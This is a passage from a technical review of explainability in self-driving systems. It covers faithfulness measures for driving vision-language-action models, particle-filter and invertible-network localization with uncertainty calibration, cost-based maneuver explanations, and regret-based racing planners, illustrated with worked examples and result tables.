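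Renz and colleagues compared three ways of ranking vehicles by importance. PlanT's attention weights scored 96.82. Ranking by distance scored only 29.13, so the nearest vehicle is often not the most important one. The third ranking came from PlanCNN, a planner that receives the same information as an image. It ranked vehicles by how far the planned path moved when each one was deleted, and it scored 82.83.

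The score has a practical advantage over a plausibility rating, because a bad ranking leads to visibly bad driving. But it measures whether the top-ranked vehicle matters to the expert. A planner could give the right vehicle the most attention, then compute a path without using it, and still score well. High scores therefore show that the ranking is useful, but not that it explains PlanT's own decisions. Renz and colleagues conclude that PlanT is more explainable than planners like PlanCNN, but the two planners differ in their design and in how the researchers extracted the rankings, so part of the gap may come from the deletion method.

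Even a perfect ranking explains little, because it identifies one vehicle but doesn't show what the planner would do if that vehicle were farther away, or were a construction site without cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the problems with PlanT's successor by changing the scene and observing the planned path. This method comes closer to Gilpin's idea of anticipating behavior in more situations.

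### Measures from 2026

Several groups have since proposed measures for planners that produce an explanation along with each trajectory. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, built one that reports how strongly each of six rules "presses" on its plan: avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, staying within the car's physical limits, comfort, and making progress. Each rule has a cost *J* that grows as the trajectory *X* violates it in scene *S*. The pressure is the size of the cost's gradient, in other words how quickly the cost would change if the trajectory shifted slightly:

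*g* = √( ‖∇*J*(*X*, *S*)‖² / *D* )

where *D* is the number of values that make up the trajectory. A small network learns to estimate a scaled version of these pressures while the car drives. Ye and colleagues evaluate it by how well its estimates match the calculated gradients, in order, in size and in which rule comes out on top. They also check whether high pressure now goes with high risk shortly afterwards, within two seconds for collisions and eight for most other rules, and report that it consistently does.

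Those tests show that the small network imitates the gradients and that the gradients track danger, but not that a rule caused the plan. The formula contains the trajectory and the scene but nothing about the planner, so two planners that produced the same trajectory in the same scene would get the same pressures. The pressures can also fail to reflect the reason for a decision. If the car brakes early for a cyclist and leaves plenty of room, the plan does not violate the collision rule, so the collision pressure is close to zero.

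*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a network's written reasoning affects its driving. The four networks studied take in camera images, write out their reasoning and then produce a trajectory. The researchers kept the images the same, changed the written reasoning (for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and measured how far the trajectory moved. Since any change of wording might shift it a little, they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

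In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory on average about 3% as much as blanking every camera did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it almost 16% as much, so these models depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning. The most responsive model, Alpamayo-1.5, reached 19%. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between text and trajectory weak overall. That seems too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5, because blanking every camera is an extreme comparison and the edit behind the 19% figure moved the end of the planned path by about 2.1 meters, more than half the width of a typical lane.

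A second result shows why fidelity and faithful explanation need separate names. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its trajectory went that way in 187 of 202 scenes. A passenger could predict the direction from the text with 93% accuracy, even though editing the text hardly affected the path. The text and the path may both depend on something else, such as the navigation instruction that the model also receives. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text affected its path more, but the path went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of those mismatches may come from the measure, which is based on the side where the path ends. A car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend, as its text described, still ends up on the right and counts as a mismatch.

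Checking that a model's text and trajectory agree is not enough to show that the text determined the trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally. It checks five links, including whether the scene description fits the image, whether the stated justification fits the description, and whether the trajectory carries out the stated maneuver. An explanation passes only if all five hold. The paper proves that, given perfect checks, a model whose decisions really run through its text would always pass, so a failure reveals a problem. But it also proves that a model can pass while computing its trajectory by another route.

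*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects matter. It labels an object active if the car would have moved differently without it, such as a cyclist in the lane; dormant if it could soon start to matter, such as a pedestrian waiting at the curb; and a distractor if it is merely visible, such as a van parked well out of the way. The dormant category is especially relevant to completeness because it covers what the car might do next. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of 7,285 questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing.

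Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.1) between the quality of a model's answers and the accuracy of its trajectories, and conclude that language and driving are decoupled. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and +0.5, so this is weak evidence. The questions also concern recorded drives that the model did not control, so a model could correctly explain why the recorded car stopped and still misreport the reasons for its own driving decisions.

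The measure closest to Gilpin's definition comes from research on language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves the prediction. By this test, "I braked for a cyclist" could make the prediction less accurate than with no explanation if the related question were about a motorcycle.

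### Rudin's alternative

All these measures are designed for systems that are hard to understand and need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers should instead use models that people can understand, because explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm.

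Part of the argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. The 92% rule in the invented example is wrong in 80 moments out of 1,000, and its reader cannot tell which. Rudin also argues that, contrary to what many engineers assume, a readable model often doesn't have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized quantities. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), reports Rudin's proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

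The evidence from simulated driving is mixed. Renz and colleagues compared PlanT, a learned planner, with a rule-based planner that had the same inputs and assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed. The rule-based planner drove cautiously, often got stuck, and scored less than half as well as PlanT. In later tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the rule-based expert scored 61.55 on CARLA's official validation routes against 28.6 for the learned planner, but the learned planner did slightly better on an easier set of routes (74.7 to 73). The expert had two advantages that it would not have on real streets. Its rules were written for the simulator's own scenarios, and it received details, such as roadside fences, that the learned planner did not.

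All of these planners also received a list of objects from the simulator. A real car has to find objects such as cyclists in pixels and lidar points, whereas readable models work best with meaningful quantities. Bellone and colleagues therefore recommend combining readable rules for decisions such as lane changes with neural networks for detecting objects. They consider a fully readable self-driving car impractical for now.

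Rudin asks whether choosing a readable system over an unreadable one sacrifices performance, whereas Gilpin and colleagues compare descriptions of a single system. If Rudin is right, a manufacturer can switch to a readable planner without making the car drive worse, but a passenger will still want an explanation shorter than the planner's code.

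## How can a car explain where it thinks it is?

Localization is a good place to test Rudin's advice, because engineers already have an interpretable method for finding a car's pose from a map and a lidar scan, and researchers now propose replacing it with neural networks. Errors in the pose affect every later module that relies on it. Zheng and colleagues want an explanation to include an estimate of how uncertain the pose is and, if the system fails to find the car on the map, an account of when and why it failed.

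A scan is a list of distances, and places far apart can produce nearly the same one. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) plots the probability of each pose after a robot has taken a single scan in a corridor. Most of the probability is spread along the corridor in two bands, because the walls look much the same along its length. A car can have the same problem where two parallel streets have identical houses, and an accurate explanation of its position would then have to mention both streets.

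### Particles on a map

Monte Carlo localization, which Dellaert, Fox and colleagues introduced in *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (1999), deals with the ambiguity by keeping many guesses. Each guess is a particle, a complete pose on the map. When the car moves, the software moves every particle by the distance measured at the wheels, plus a random error. When a scan arrives, the software calculates how well it fits the map from each particle's pose and gives the better fits more weight. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the good guesses and drops the bad ones.

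Thrun and colleagues derive the procedure from Bayes' rule:

Bel(*x*ₜ) = *η* · *p*(*o*ₜ | *x*ₜ) · ∫ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) Bel(*x*ₜ₋₁) d*x*ₜ₋₁

Bel(*x*ₜ) is the probability of pose *x* at time *t*. The integral updates the previous probabilities using the measured motion *a*. *p*(*o*ₜ | *x*ₜ) is the probability of getting scan *o* from that pose, and *η* scales the results so that they total one. The particles approximate this formula.

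In an invented example, 1,000 particles start out evenly divided among four places, A to D. The first scan has a likelihood of 0.8 at A and B, which are matching spots on parallel streets, and 0.2 at C and D. After redrawing, about 400 particles are at A, 400 at B and 100 each at C and D. The car then passes a gap between houses that exists only on A's street, so the next scan has a likelihood of 0.9 at A and 0.1 elsewhere. After another redraw, A has about 86% of the particles and B about 10%, a change that anyone who can read a map can follow.

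The original demonstrations looked much the same. *Monte Carlo Localization* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) describes a robot that started in an office building with particles scattered over the entire floor plan. After the robot had driven about a meter, the particles had gathered at two places that it couldn't tell apart because the building was symmetrical. Two meters later, most of the particles surrounded the correct place.

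Zheng and colleagues consider the method interpretable because its particles are explicit poses, their scatter shows the uncertainty, and engineers can tune the method with physically meaningful parameters. They object that its randomness makes the estimated pose jitter.

Most readers, however, still need a simplified version of the particle cloud. *Transformer-based Monte Carlo Localization in Construction Meshes* (Kramer, Talbot and colleagues, 2026) tracks a robot on building sites with 1,000 particles and calls the full set "not directly interpretable". Its software looks for clusters of at least 100 particles and reports the center of the largest. If a car used this method and had 600 particles on one street and 400 on the next, the reported pose would be clear but would omit the 40% chance that the car was on the second street. If the software finds no cluster, it reports the average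 of all the particles, which could fall inside a house. A list of clusters with their shares of the particles would be almost as short and much more complete.

### When a tight cluster is wrong

A cluster's share of the particles is a reliable probability only if the filter's assumptions hold. One assumption is that each laser beam supplies independent evidence, which lets the filter multiply the beams' likelihoods. Thrun and colleagues point out that people near the robot violate this assumption, since one person often blocks several beams. Suppose each of 270 beam readings is 10% more likely at pose A than at pose B. Multiplying the likelihoods favors A by 1.1²⁷⁰, or about 150 billion to one. If the beams contain only 27 independent pieces of evidence, the correct figure is 1.1²⁷, or about 13 to one.

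Very accurate sensors can also make a particle filter less reliable. Thrun and colleagues simulated a robot that had to locate an object with its camera, using 1,000 particles. The method worked best with 10% to 20% sensor noise and became worse when the noise was very low. With a precise sensor, only particles extremely close to the true location get any weight, and there may be none there. Engineers often respond by overstating the sensor's noise in the filter's settings, or by scattering some random particles over the map. Thrun and colleagues call these fixes mathematically questionable, because the particles no longer converge to the correct probabilities, however many there are. A year earlier, the same four researchers had called adding random particles formally legitimate if the filter weights them properly. In practice, a filter that recovers better from mistakes may therefore have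 a spread of particles that is harder to interpret.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still suggests adding random particles to handle the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot without its software registering the move. A car could have this problem after being towed. Without the random particles, all the others would stay clustered tightly on the old street, and the display would show a precise, readable position that was wrong.

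Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, reduce the spread to one number, the typical distance of the particles from their average. They include the random particles, so the number rises when the filter detects that it may be lost. They warn that particle filters tend to be overconfident, and treat the number as the filter's reported uncertainty, not a guaranteed limit on the error. They tested their software on a small indoor drone with four range sensors. It also rejects beams that don't match the map, for example because something is moving in front of a wall. A log of rejected beams could partly explain why localization failed, which the spread alone cannot do.

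### A network that runs in both directions

*Local_INN* (Zang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces both the particle filter and the map file with a neural network, trained separately for each map. A simulator can easily calculate the scan from a map and a pose, but going from the scan back to the pose is ambiguous. Local_INN learns both directions with an invertible network, whose calculation can be run backwards exactly.

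Such a network needs as many outputs as inputs, but in these experiments a flat lidar scan has 270 distances and a pose has only three numbers. The method expands the pose to 60 numbers, using sines and cosines of increasing frequency. It compresses the scan to 54 numbers with a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses data and a decoder that approximately restores it. Six more numbers, called the latent variable, bring the total to 60 and are meant to hold the information about the pose that the scan does not provide.

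The network consists of six coupling blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and computes:

*v*₁ = *u*₁ ⊙ exp(*s*₂(*u*₂, *c*)) + *t*₂(*u*₂, *c*)

*v*₂ = *u*₂ ⊙ exp(*s*₁(*v*₁, *c*)) + *t*₁(*v*₁, *c*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The functions *s* and *t* are small neural networks that produce a scaling and a shift, and *c* encodes a hint about the car's previous position. To run the block backwards, the software solves for the second half first:

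*u*₂ = (*v*₂ − *t*₁(*v*₁, *c*)) ⊙ exp(−*s*₁(*v*₁, *c*))

*u*₁ = (*v*₁ − *t*₂(*u*₂, *c*)) ⊙ exp(−*s*₂(*u*₂, *c*))

This works because *v*₁ is available at the output, so the software can recompute *s*₁ and *t*₁ and undo them to recover *u*₂. It then needs only *u*₂ to recompute *s*₂ and *t*₂. The software never has to invert the small networks themselves, and the division is always possible because the exponential is never zero.

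Suppose a block has one number in each half, *u*₁ = 2 and *u*₂ = 3. If the first pair of networks gives a scale of 2 and a shift of 1 for an input of 3, then *v*₁ = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. If the second pair gives a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 4 for an input of 5, then *v*₂ = 3 × 0.5 + 4 = 5.5. Going backwards, putting 5 into the second pair gives the same scale of 0.5 and shift of 4, so *u*₂ = (5.5 − 4) / 0.5 = 3. Putting that 3 into the first pair gives the same scale of 2 and shift of 1, so *u*₁ = (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

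To localize the car, the software compresses the current scan, draws six latent values at random from a normal distribution, and runs the network backwards to get a pose. Repeating this with new draws gives more poses, and their covariance serves as the uncertainty estimate. The hint *c*, which is the previous pose rounded to one of 1,000 zones, helps when two distant places look alike. Run forwards, the network turns any pose into the scan it associates with that pose. Plotting many of these scans together redraws the map.

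### How fast and how accurate

Zang and colleagues tested Local_INN on a one-tenth-scale racing car after training it on 100,000 simulated pairs of poses and scans for each map. The network ran at 270 Hz (updates per second) on the car's small computer, while a particle filter ran at 45 Hz. At 10 meters per second, a car travels 22 centimeters between updates at 45 Hz and less than 4 at 270 Hz. But this comparison favors the network, because it ran at only 48 Hz before the researchers optimized its code, and they had deliberately set up the particle filter to run at about that rate. A particle filter also runs faster with fewer particles. Local_INN's better result at high driving speeds is more persuasive. Its error did not grow as the car went faster, while the particle filter's did.

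For three-dimensional lidar, Zang and colleagues used a simulated town and two public collections of recorded drives, Mulran and Apollo. On scans held back from the same recording sessions, the position errors were 0.29 meters on Mulran and 0.50 on Apollo, with heading errors of about a quarter of a degree. On recordings from another date, the errors rose to 1.41 meters and 1.00 degree on Mulran, and 1.22 meters and 0.53 degrees on Apollo. An error of 1.4 meters to the side could put a car in the wrong lane. Zang and colleagues call their results on par with the state of the art, which is generous for position. An earlier method in their own comparison had position errors of 0.83 meters on Mulran and 0.57 on Apollo, although its heading errors were above 3 degrees.

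### Was the uncertainty calibrated?

Zheng and colleagues argue that Local_INN is more explainable than other learned methods, partly because it reports its uncertainty. That helps only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual errors. For example, the true pose should lie inside the stated 95% region about 95% of the time. Zang and colleagues report no test of calibration.

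Instead, Zheng and colleagues combined the network's poses with motion measurements from the car, using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to sources with lower estimated uncertainty. Accuracy improved considerably where the map was ambiguous, and they conclude that the covariance is "very effective in revealing the confidence of the network". But accuracy can improve even when the covariance is wrong. For example, the motion measurements and the network might each have a typical error of 10 centimeters, independent of each other, while the network's estimate of its own error is 5. The filter then gives the network 80% of the weight instead of 50%. The combined error is 8.2 centimeters, which is better than either source alone, but the filter's estimate of that error is 4.5, too low by almost half. A comparison with a fixed covariance would at least have shown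 whether the network's own uncertainty estimates were responsible for the improvement.

The training method doesn't guarantee calibration either. At each step, the network produces several poses from random draws, and one term of the training loss counts only the pose closest to the truth. This term rewards the network when any of its guesses is close, whether or not it produces each possibility in the right proportion. Zang and colleagues say that sampling the latent variable recovers the full distribution of possible poses. For that to be true, the six latent numbers from the forward pass should follow the normal distribution that the software later samples, but none of the five loss terms requires this.

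Changed streets are a further difficulty because sampling reflects ambiguity in the network's training data, which does not include a new building or a new row of parked trucks. Errors on Mulran were almost five times as large on another date. A useful uncertainty estimate would have grown with them, but Zang and colleagues do not report whether theirs did.

### What the redrawn map can explain

The second advantage Zheng and colleagues claim is the redrawn map. After a failure, engineers can compare it with the original and train the network on more data from places it has learned badly. In the published examples, the redrawn maps largely match the real ones but lose detail at sharp corners.

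The comparison has a real basis because both directions use the same coupling blocks with the same learned numbers. The compression step differs, though, because localization uses the autoencoder's encoder, while drawing the map uses its decoder. A blurred corner may therefore come from the decoder and have no effect on localization.

Some errors can also have causes that don't show in the redrawn map. If a truck hides a wall, the error may come from the scan even though the map is perfect. If the previous pose was wrong, the network may have received the wrong zone as its hint. Zang and colleagues judged the redrawn maps by eye, and neither they nor Zheng and colleagues tested whether errors were larger where the maps were badly drawn.

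It is more informative to compare the measured scan with the one the network produces at a particular pose. Local_INN does this when it has no previous pose to start from. The software begins with random zones, computes possible poses for each, and redraws the scan at each pose. Zones whose redrawn scans match the measurement get more weight. An engineer can plot the two scans together and see, for instance, that a wall should be 3 meters away at the rejected pose but is actually 8 meters away. Zang and colleagues ran 2,000 trials in each environment and recorded the results after ten scans:

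| Environment | Correct pose ranked first | Correct pose in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Race track | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Symmetrical hallway | 66.4% | 91.1% |
| Outdoor map | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mulran | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Apollo | 82.5% | 83.0% |

In the hallway, the software often ranked the wrong place first, but in about three-quarters of those cases the right one was still in the top five. Showing five candidates would therefore make the explanation much more complete. On Apollo it would hardly help, because when the first choice was wrong, the right place was almost never on the list. Zang and colleagues expect the ranking to settle on the correct pose eventually as more scans arrive. But the published procedure adds no new random zones after the start, so it may not recover a correct zone after losing it.

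A particle filter provides the same kind of comparison, and it checks the scan against the actual map. Zheng and colleagues make their comparison with networks that output only a pose. The plots are an advantage over those networks, but not over a particle filter.

The autoencoder compresses each flat scan to a fifth of its size, which Zheng and colleagues concede reduces completeness. Nobody has described which details survive. If the compression removes a signpost, the network cannot distinguish two places that differ only by that signpost, and an engineer could not predict this confusion from the map. The compression also reduces interpretability because the 54 numbers are unlabelled.

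### A learned map inside a particle filter

*Improving Indoor Localization Accuracy by Using an Efficient Implicit Neural Map Representation* (Kuang, Pan et al., 2025) keeps the particles and uses a neural network only for the map. For any point on the floor plan, the network estimates the distance to the nearest surface and the distance along the laser beam. The software places the measured scan at each particle's pose. If the pose is right, the ends of the beams should lie on walls, so both distances should be close to zero. The particle's weight is proportional to exp(−*λ* · *d*), where *d* is the average of these distances over the scan.

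Kuang and colleagues tested this on five recordings from a wheeled robot in offices, a kitchen and a long corridor. Their method located the robot in all 25 runs, with position errors between 2 and 6 centimeters. AMCL, a widely used conventional filter, succeeded in all its runs on one recording and in none on three others. Kuang's method needed 80,000 particles and ran at 4 Hz while it searched the whole map, then averaged about 180 Hz over a complete recording with 1,000 particles. Those speeds come from a desktop computer, so they are not comparable with Local_INN's.

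This design helps with explanation because the particles, its guesses about position, are still visible on a map, and the opaque part produces distances in meters that an engineer can check with a tape measure. Zheng and colleagues had described a choice between interpretable traditional methods and learned methods that perform better, but Kuang and colleagues improved accuracy while keeping the particles, at least indoors.

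They did not test calibration either, and the spread of their particles depends on *λ*, a constant someone has to choose. If a scan fits pose A better than pose B by an average of 5 centimeters, a *λ* of 10 per meter favors A by 1.6 to one and a *λ* of 100 favors it by about 148 to one, so the choice of *λ* can make the same scan look like weak or overwhelming evidence.

### Better measures of uncertainty

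Kramer and colleagues also combine learning with particles. Their network outputs likely positions for each scan, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. When confidence is low, the scan changes the particles' weights less, so more alternative positions remain. In one building, the share of estimates within a meter of the truth rose from 49% to 91% when they added the confidence output. Confidence fell in hallways and staircases, where errors were larger, so people can read a low value as a warning. However, a confidence of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of being within any particular distance.

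Other learned estimates come closer to giving a reason. The system in *From Single Scan to Sequential Consistency* (2026) assigns low uncertainty to building walls and higher uncertainty to road surfaces and noise, so an engineer can see which parts of a scan are most useful for localization. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) predicts from a single scan how uncertain the match with the map will be, which could warn of a difficult place before the matching starts.

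Komorowski (2026), in *UQ-Loc*, did measure calibration, using recordings from a car in Oxford and a wheeled robot on a university campus. The network predicts where each small block of a scan belongs on the map and how uncertain that prediction is. Komorowski compared the stated and actual frequencies at 19 confidence levels and found average gaps of 1.4 and 1.0 percentage points, with slight overconfidence. This is a very good result, but it applies to individual blocks, not to the car's pose. Neighboring blocks probably share causes of error, so the confidence in a pose calculated from thousands of them could still be far too high. Calibration may also be worse in some places than the average suggests. On one Oxford drive, the system located 89.1% of scans to within a meter and 2 degrees, and the failures were concentrated in a few areas.

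An invertible network could in principle be calibrated. *You Only Flow Once* (2026) uses the same family of networks to produce calibrated estimates from radar, though for people's body positions rather than for vehicles.

*Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) applies conformal prediction to systems that build a map while they localize. This method sets error limits from past errors, without knowing how the estimator works. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 95%, the limit is the 95th smallest error, and the next error will be within it at least 95% of the time. A passenger could understand a statement like "within 30 centimeters, 95% of the time". The guarantee requires the new situation to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, so errors collected in summer would not support the same guarantee in fresh snow.

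## How can a car explain the maneuver it chose?

Even when a car knows its position to within 30 centimeters, it still has to decide whether to stay behind a cyclist or overtake. If it stays behind, a passenger may want to know why. Many planners choose a maneuver by adding up penalties that engineers wrote by hand. In their position paper, Zheng and colleagues treat these penalties as the traditional source of explanations in planning, because each one represents an aim people understand, such as keeping away from obstacles, driving fast or avoiding sideways acceleration.

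### Adding up the costs

FrenetiX, an open-source planner, works this way. According to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), it generates many short candidate trajectories, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the one with the lowest cost. *PlannerForge* (2026), a framework for testing planners, lists 13 named weights in FrenetiX, including ones for acceleration, distance to obstacles and offset from the lane center. Planners of this kind usually minimize a weighted sum:

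cost(*τ*) = *θ*₁*c*₁(*τ*) + *θ*₂*c*₂(*τ*) + …

Each *c* measures one property of the trajectory *τ*, and its weight *θ* sets how much that property counts. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes a planner that optimizes written aims of this kind, handling traffic rules, obstacles and smoothness together. The planner had driven about 68,000 kilometers on city streets by May 2018.

In a made-up case with the cyclist, the planner has three candidates. The numbers are costs after weighting.

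| Cost | Stay behind | Overtake with 1 meter to spare | Overtake with 2 meters to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Slow driving | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from the lane center | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The car stays behind because 9 is the lowest total. This breakdown is a faithful explanation because the car used these sums to choose its maneuver. It also supports predictions. If an engineer raised the weight on slow driving by a quarter, the totals would become 11, 12.25 and 10.25, and the car would overtake with 2 meters to spare.

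The table doesn't show why slow driving has its particular weight. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* (2024) calls the weights in its own planner "highly sensitive and hand-tuned", so an engineer may have tried several values and chosen one because they liked how the car drove. It is also hard to predict how a new weight will affect a whole drive. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) reports that, in tests, a higher weight on lane position kept the vehicle nearer the center but raised its cost for obstacle distance. All the weights seemed to affect curvature, with no clear pattern.

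Familiar labels can also mislead. In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025), the planner's desired speed depends on the permitted speed and on a sideways acceleration limit of 4 meters per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 25 meters, that acceleration limit allows 10 meters per second (36 km/h). A candidate at 43 km/h would therefore incur a speed cost even where the legal limit is 50 km/h, but a passenger who heard that "speed" ruled it out would probably assume it exceeded the legal limit.

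The table also covers only the candidates that the planner generated and kept. If the planner discarded a fourth path because perception reported an oncoming van, that path has no column, and the sums look the same whether or not the van was real.

Some planners learn their costs from recorded driving. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes networks that assign a cost to each place on a bird's-eye view of the road and use those costs to score trajectories. An engineer can see which places the planner avoids, but can't tell from a single learned number per place whether the reason is clearance, comfort or something else. *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction*, a Berkeley dissertation, also has the model learn its reward, but builds knowledge of social interaction into the reward's structure.

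The planner built by Ye and colleagues reports the pressure of six driving rules, but it uses written cost functions only in training. When the car drives, no rule score selects the trajectory, and a small network estimates the pressures. The top rule in these estimates matched the full calculation in about 71% of frames, so a display based on them would show the wrong rule in about 29%, even if the full calculation is always right. The estimates also correlated only weakly with later risk, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2.

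### Rather than what?

In the cyclist example, "Why did you stay behind?" has more than one correct answer. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". If the passenger means "rather than squeezing past", the main reason is closeness to the cyclist, where the gap is 8 points. If the passenger means "rather than passing with plenty of room", the main reason is distance from the lane center, where the gap is 4 points.

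Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, turn this into a procedure for ships that avoid collisions automatically. Given the chosen path *τ*\* and an alternative *τ*′ in situation *S*, they collect the costs on which the chosen path does better:

*F*_exp = { *f* : *f*(*S*, *τ*\*) < *f*(*S*, *τ*′) }

The software then picks the cost with the largest gap and translates it into a measure navigators know, such as the closest distance to the other vessel. The resulting explanation is short and comes from the numbers that determined the decision.

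It is also one-sided, because the set never includes costs that favor the alternative. In the cyclist table, staying behind scores 7 points worse than the wide pass for slow driving, a bigger gap than any that favors staying behind. A passenger who hears only about the lane center can't tell that the decision was close. Adding "although overtaking would have been faster" would help a lot and take only six words.

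Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced deck officers, who generally found them useful but reported extra workload. In one encounter with several ships, three of the four rejected the proposed maneuver because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a different maneuver. None of the planner's seven costs covered communication, so explaining those costs correctly did not address the officers' concern.

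### Racing on two scores

A list of weights means little to anyone who hasn't tuned the planner. *Game-theoretic Objective Space Planning* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a planner's settings by the driving they produce. Its two-car racing system is the position paper's planning case study.

Underneath is an ordinary cost-based planner. Eight numbers control it: seven cost weights, for properties such as the sharpest curve and the distance from the ideal racing line, and a factor that scales the speed. One setting of all eight is a policy. The researchers score a policy on how it drives over stretches of 8 seconds:

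- Aggressiveness is how much farther the car got along the track than its opponent.
- Restraint is the car's shortest time to collision at each moment, averaged over the stretch.

Before any race, a search program tries many policies, each on 120 random combinations of opponent and track section. It keeps the Pareto set, which consists of each policy that no other policy beats on one score while at least matching it on the other. The experiments also used policies close to that set.

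During a race, an action raises or lowers one score by a fixed step. With *n* scores there are 2*n* actions, so two scores give four. The planner finds the stored policy whose scores are nearest to the new target, loads its eight numbers and drives with them for the next stretch. A spectator can understand this as "the car became more aggressive".

That sentence is often slightly wrong. Suppose the car's policy scores 0.2 on aggressiveness and 0.6 on restraint, and the action raises aggressiveness to 0.3. The nearest stored policy might score 0.33 and 0.52, so restraint also falls. If the first policy is in the Pareto set, some loss of restraint is unavoidable, because a policy with more aggressiveness and the same restraint would have kept the first one out of the set.

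### Choosing by regret

To choose among the four actions, the planner relies on counterfactual regret minimization, a method from game theory in which a program plays a game against itself over many rounds. At each decision, the program calculates how much better or worse every action would have done than its current mix of actions. It values the decision as if it had deliberately steered the game there, which is the counterfactual part. These differences are the regrets. The program adds them up over the rounds, and regret matching turns the totals into new probabilities:

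*p*(*a*) = max(*R*(*a*), 0) / Σ max(*R*(*b*), 0)

*R*(*a*) is the total regret for action *a*, and the sum runs over all actions *b*. In a hypothetical first round, the program gives each of the four actions a probability of 25%, so the mix has an expected final lead of (6 − 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1 meter.

| Action | Expected final lead | Regret | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise aggressiveness | 6 m | 5 | 83% |
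| Lower aggressiveness | −2 m | −3 | 0% |
| Raise restraint | 2 m | 1 | 17% |
| Lower restraint | −2 m | −3 | 0% |

If the expected leads stay the same in the second round, the new mix gives an expected lead of 5.33 meters. Raising restraint now does 3.33 meters worse than the mix, so its total regret falls to −2.33 and the program settles on raising aggressiveness. In a real game, the opponent adapts too, so the leads change from round to round. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of self-play can find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

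A race has too many possible situations to calculate this way, so Zheng and colleagues simulated 1,638,400 short games and trained a neural network to predict the final regrets from the scores and actions so far. In a race, the car takes the action with the highest predicted regret. People can understand the four actions, but the car chooses among them using a network with 2,048 hidden units, whose output doesn't explain the choice.

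### Who won the races

Each simulated race lasted 40 seconds. The car observed its opponent for 8 seconds, then took four actions of 8 seconds each. The researchers compared cars that used the regret step with cars that kept one good policy throughout. Each win rate below comes from 4,000 races, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the regret step had no effect.

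| Track | Opponent | Win rate without regret step | Win rate with regret step | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One good policy | 51.5% | 56.9% | 0.014 |
| Familiar | Random policy | 62.4% | 67.0% | 0.004 |
| Familiar | Unseen planner | 58.6% | 59.7% | 0.086 |
| New | One good policy | 55.3% | 62.8% | 0.012 |
| New | Random policy | 62.5% | 73.8% | 0.003 |
| New | Unseen planner | 55.6% | 56.5% | 0.147 |

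The regret step helped against opponents from the same family of policies, including on a new track. Against a planner of a different design, the gains were about one percentage point and could easily be chance. These figures therefore do not fully support the position paper's claim that the improvement generalizes to unseen opponents in an unseen environment.

Zheng and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. Each car should win about half the time when both keep one good policy, but the car under test won 55.3% of the time on the new track, which suggests some bias in the set-up. The opponents also never changed their policy during a race.

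In a separate test, each car drove two laps alone. Policies from the stored set finished all 20 trials on both tracks, while two networks that learned to steer from lidar readings finished at most 30%. But the stored policies run on a hand-built planner with a precomputed racing line, which the networks did not have, so the test mostly shows the value of that planner.

### Did the two scores preserve completeness?

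The position paper concludes from the example races that planning with two scores reduces neither the planner's capability nor its completeness. The races don't directly test the claim about capability, because both columns in the table are for cars whose policies came from the two-score method. A direct test would race a game-theoretic planner that uses the two scores against one that doesn't. In any case, a higher win rate measures task performance, not completeness.

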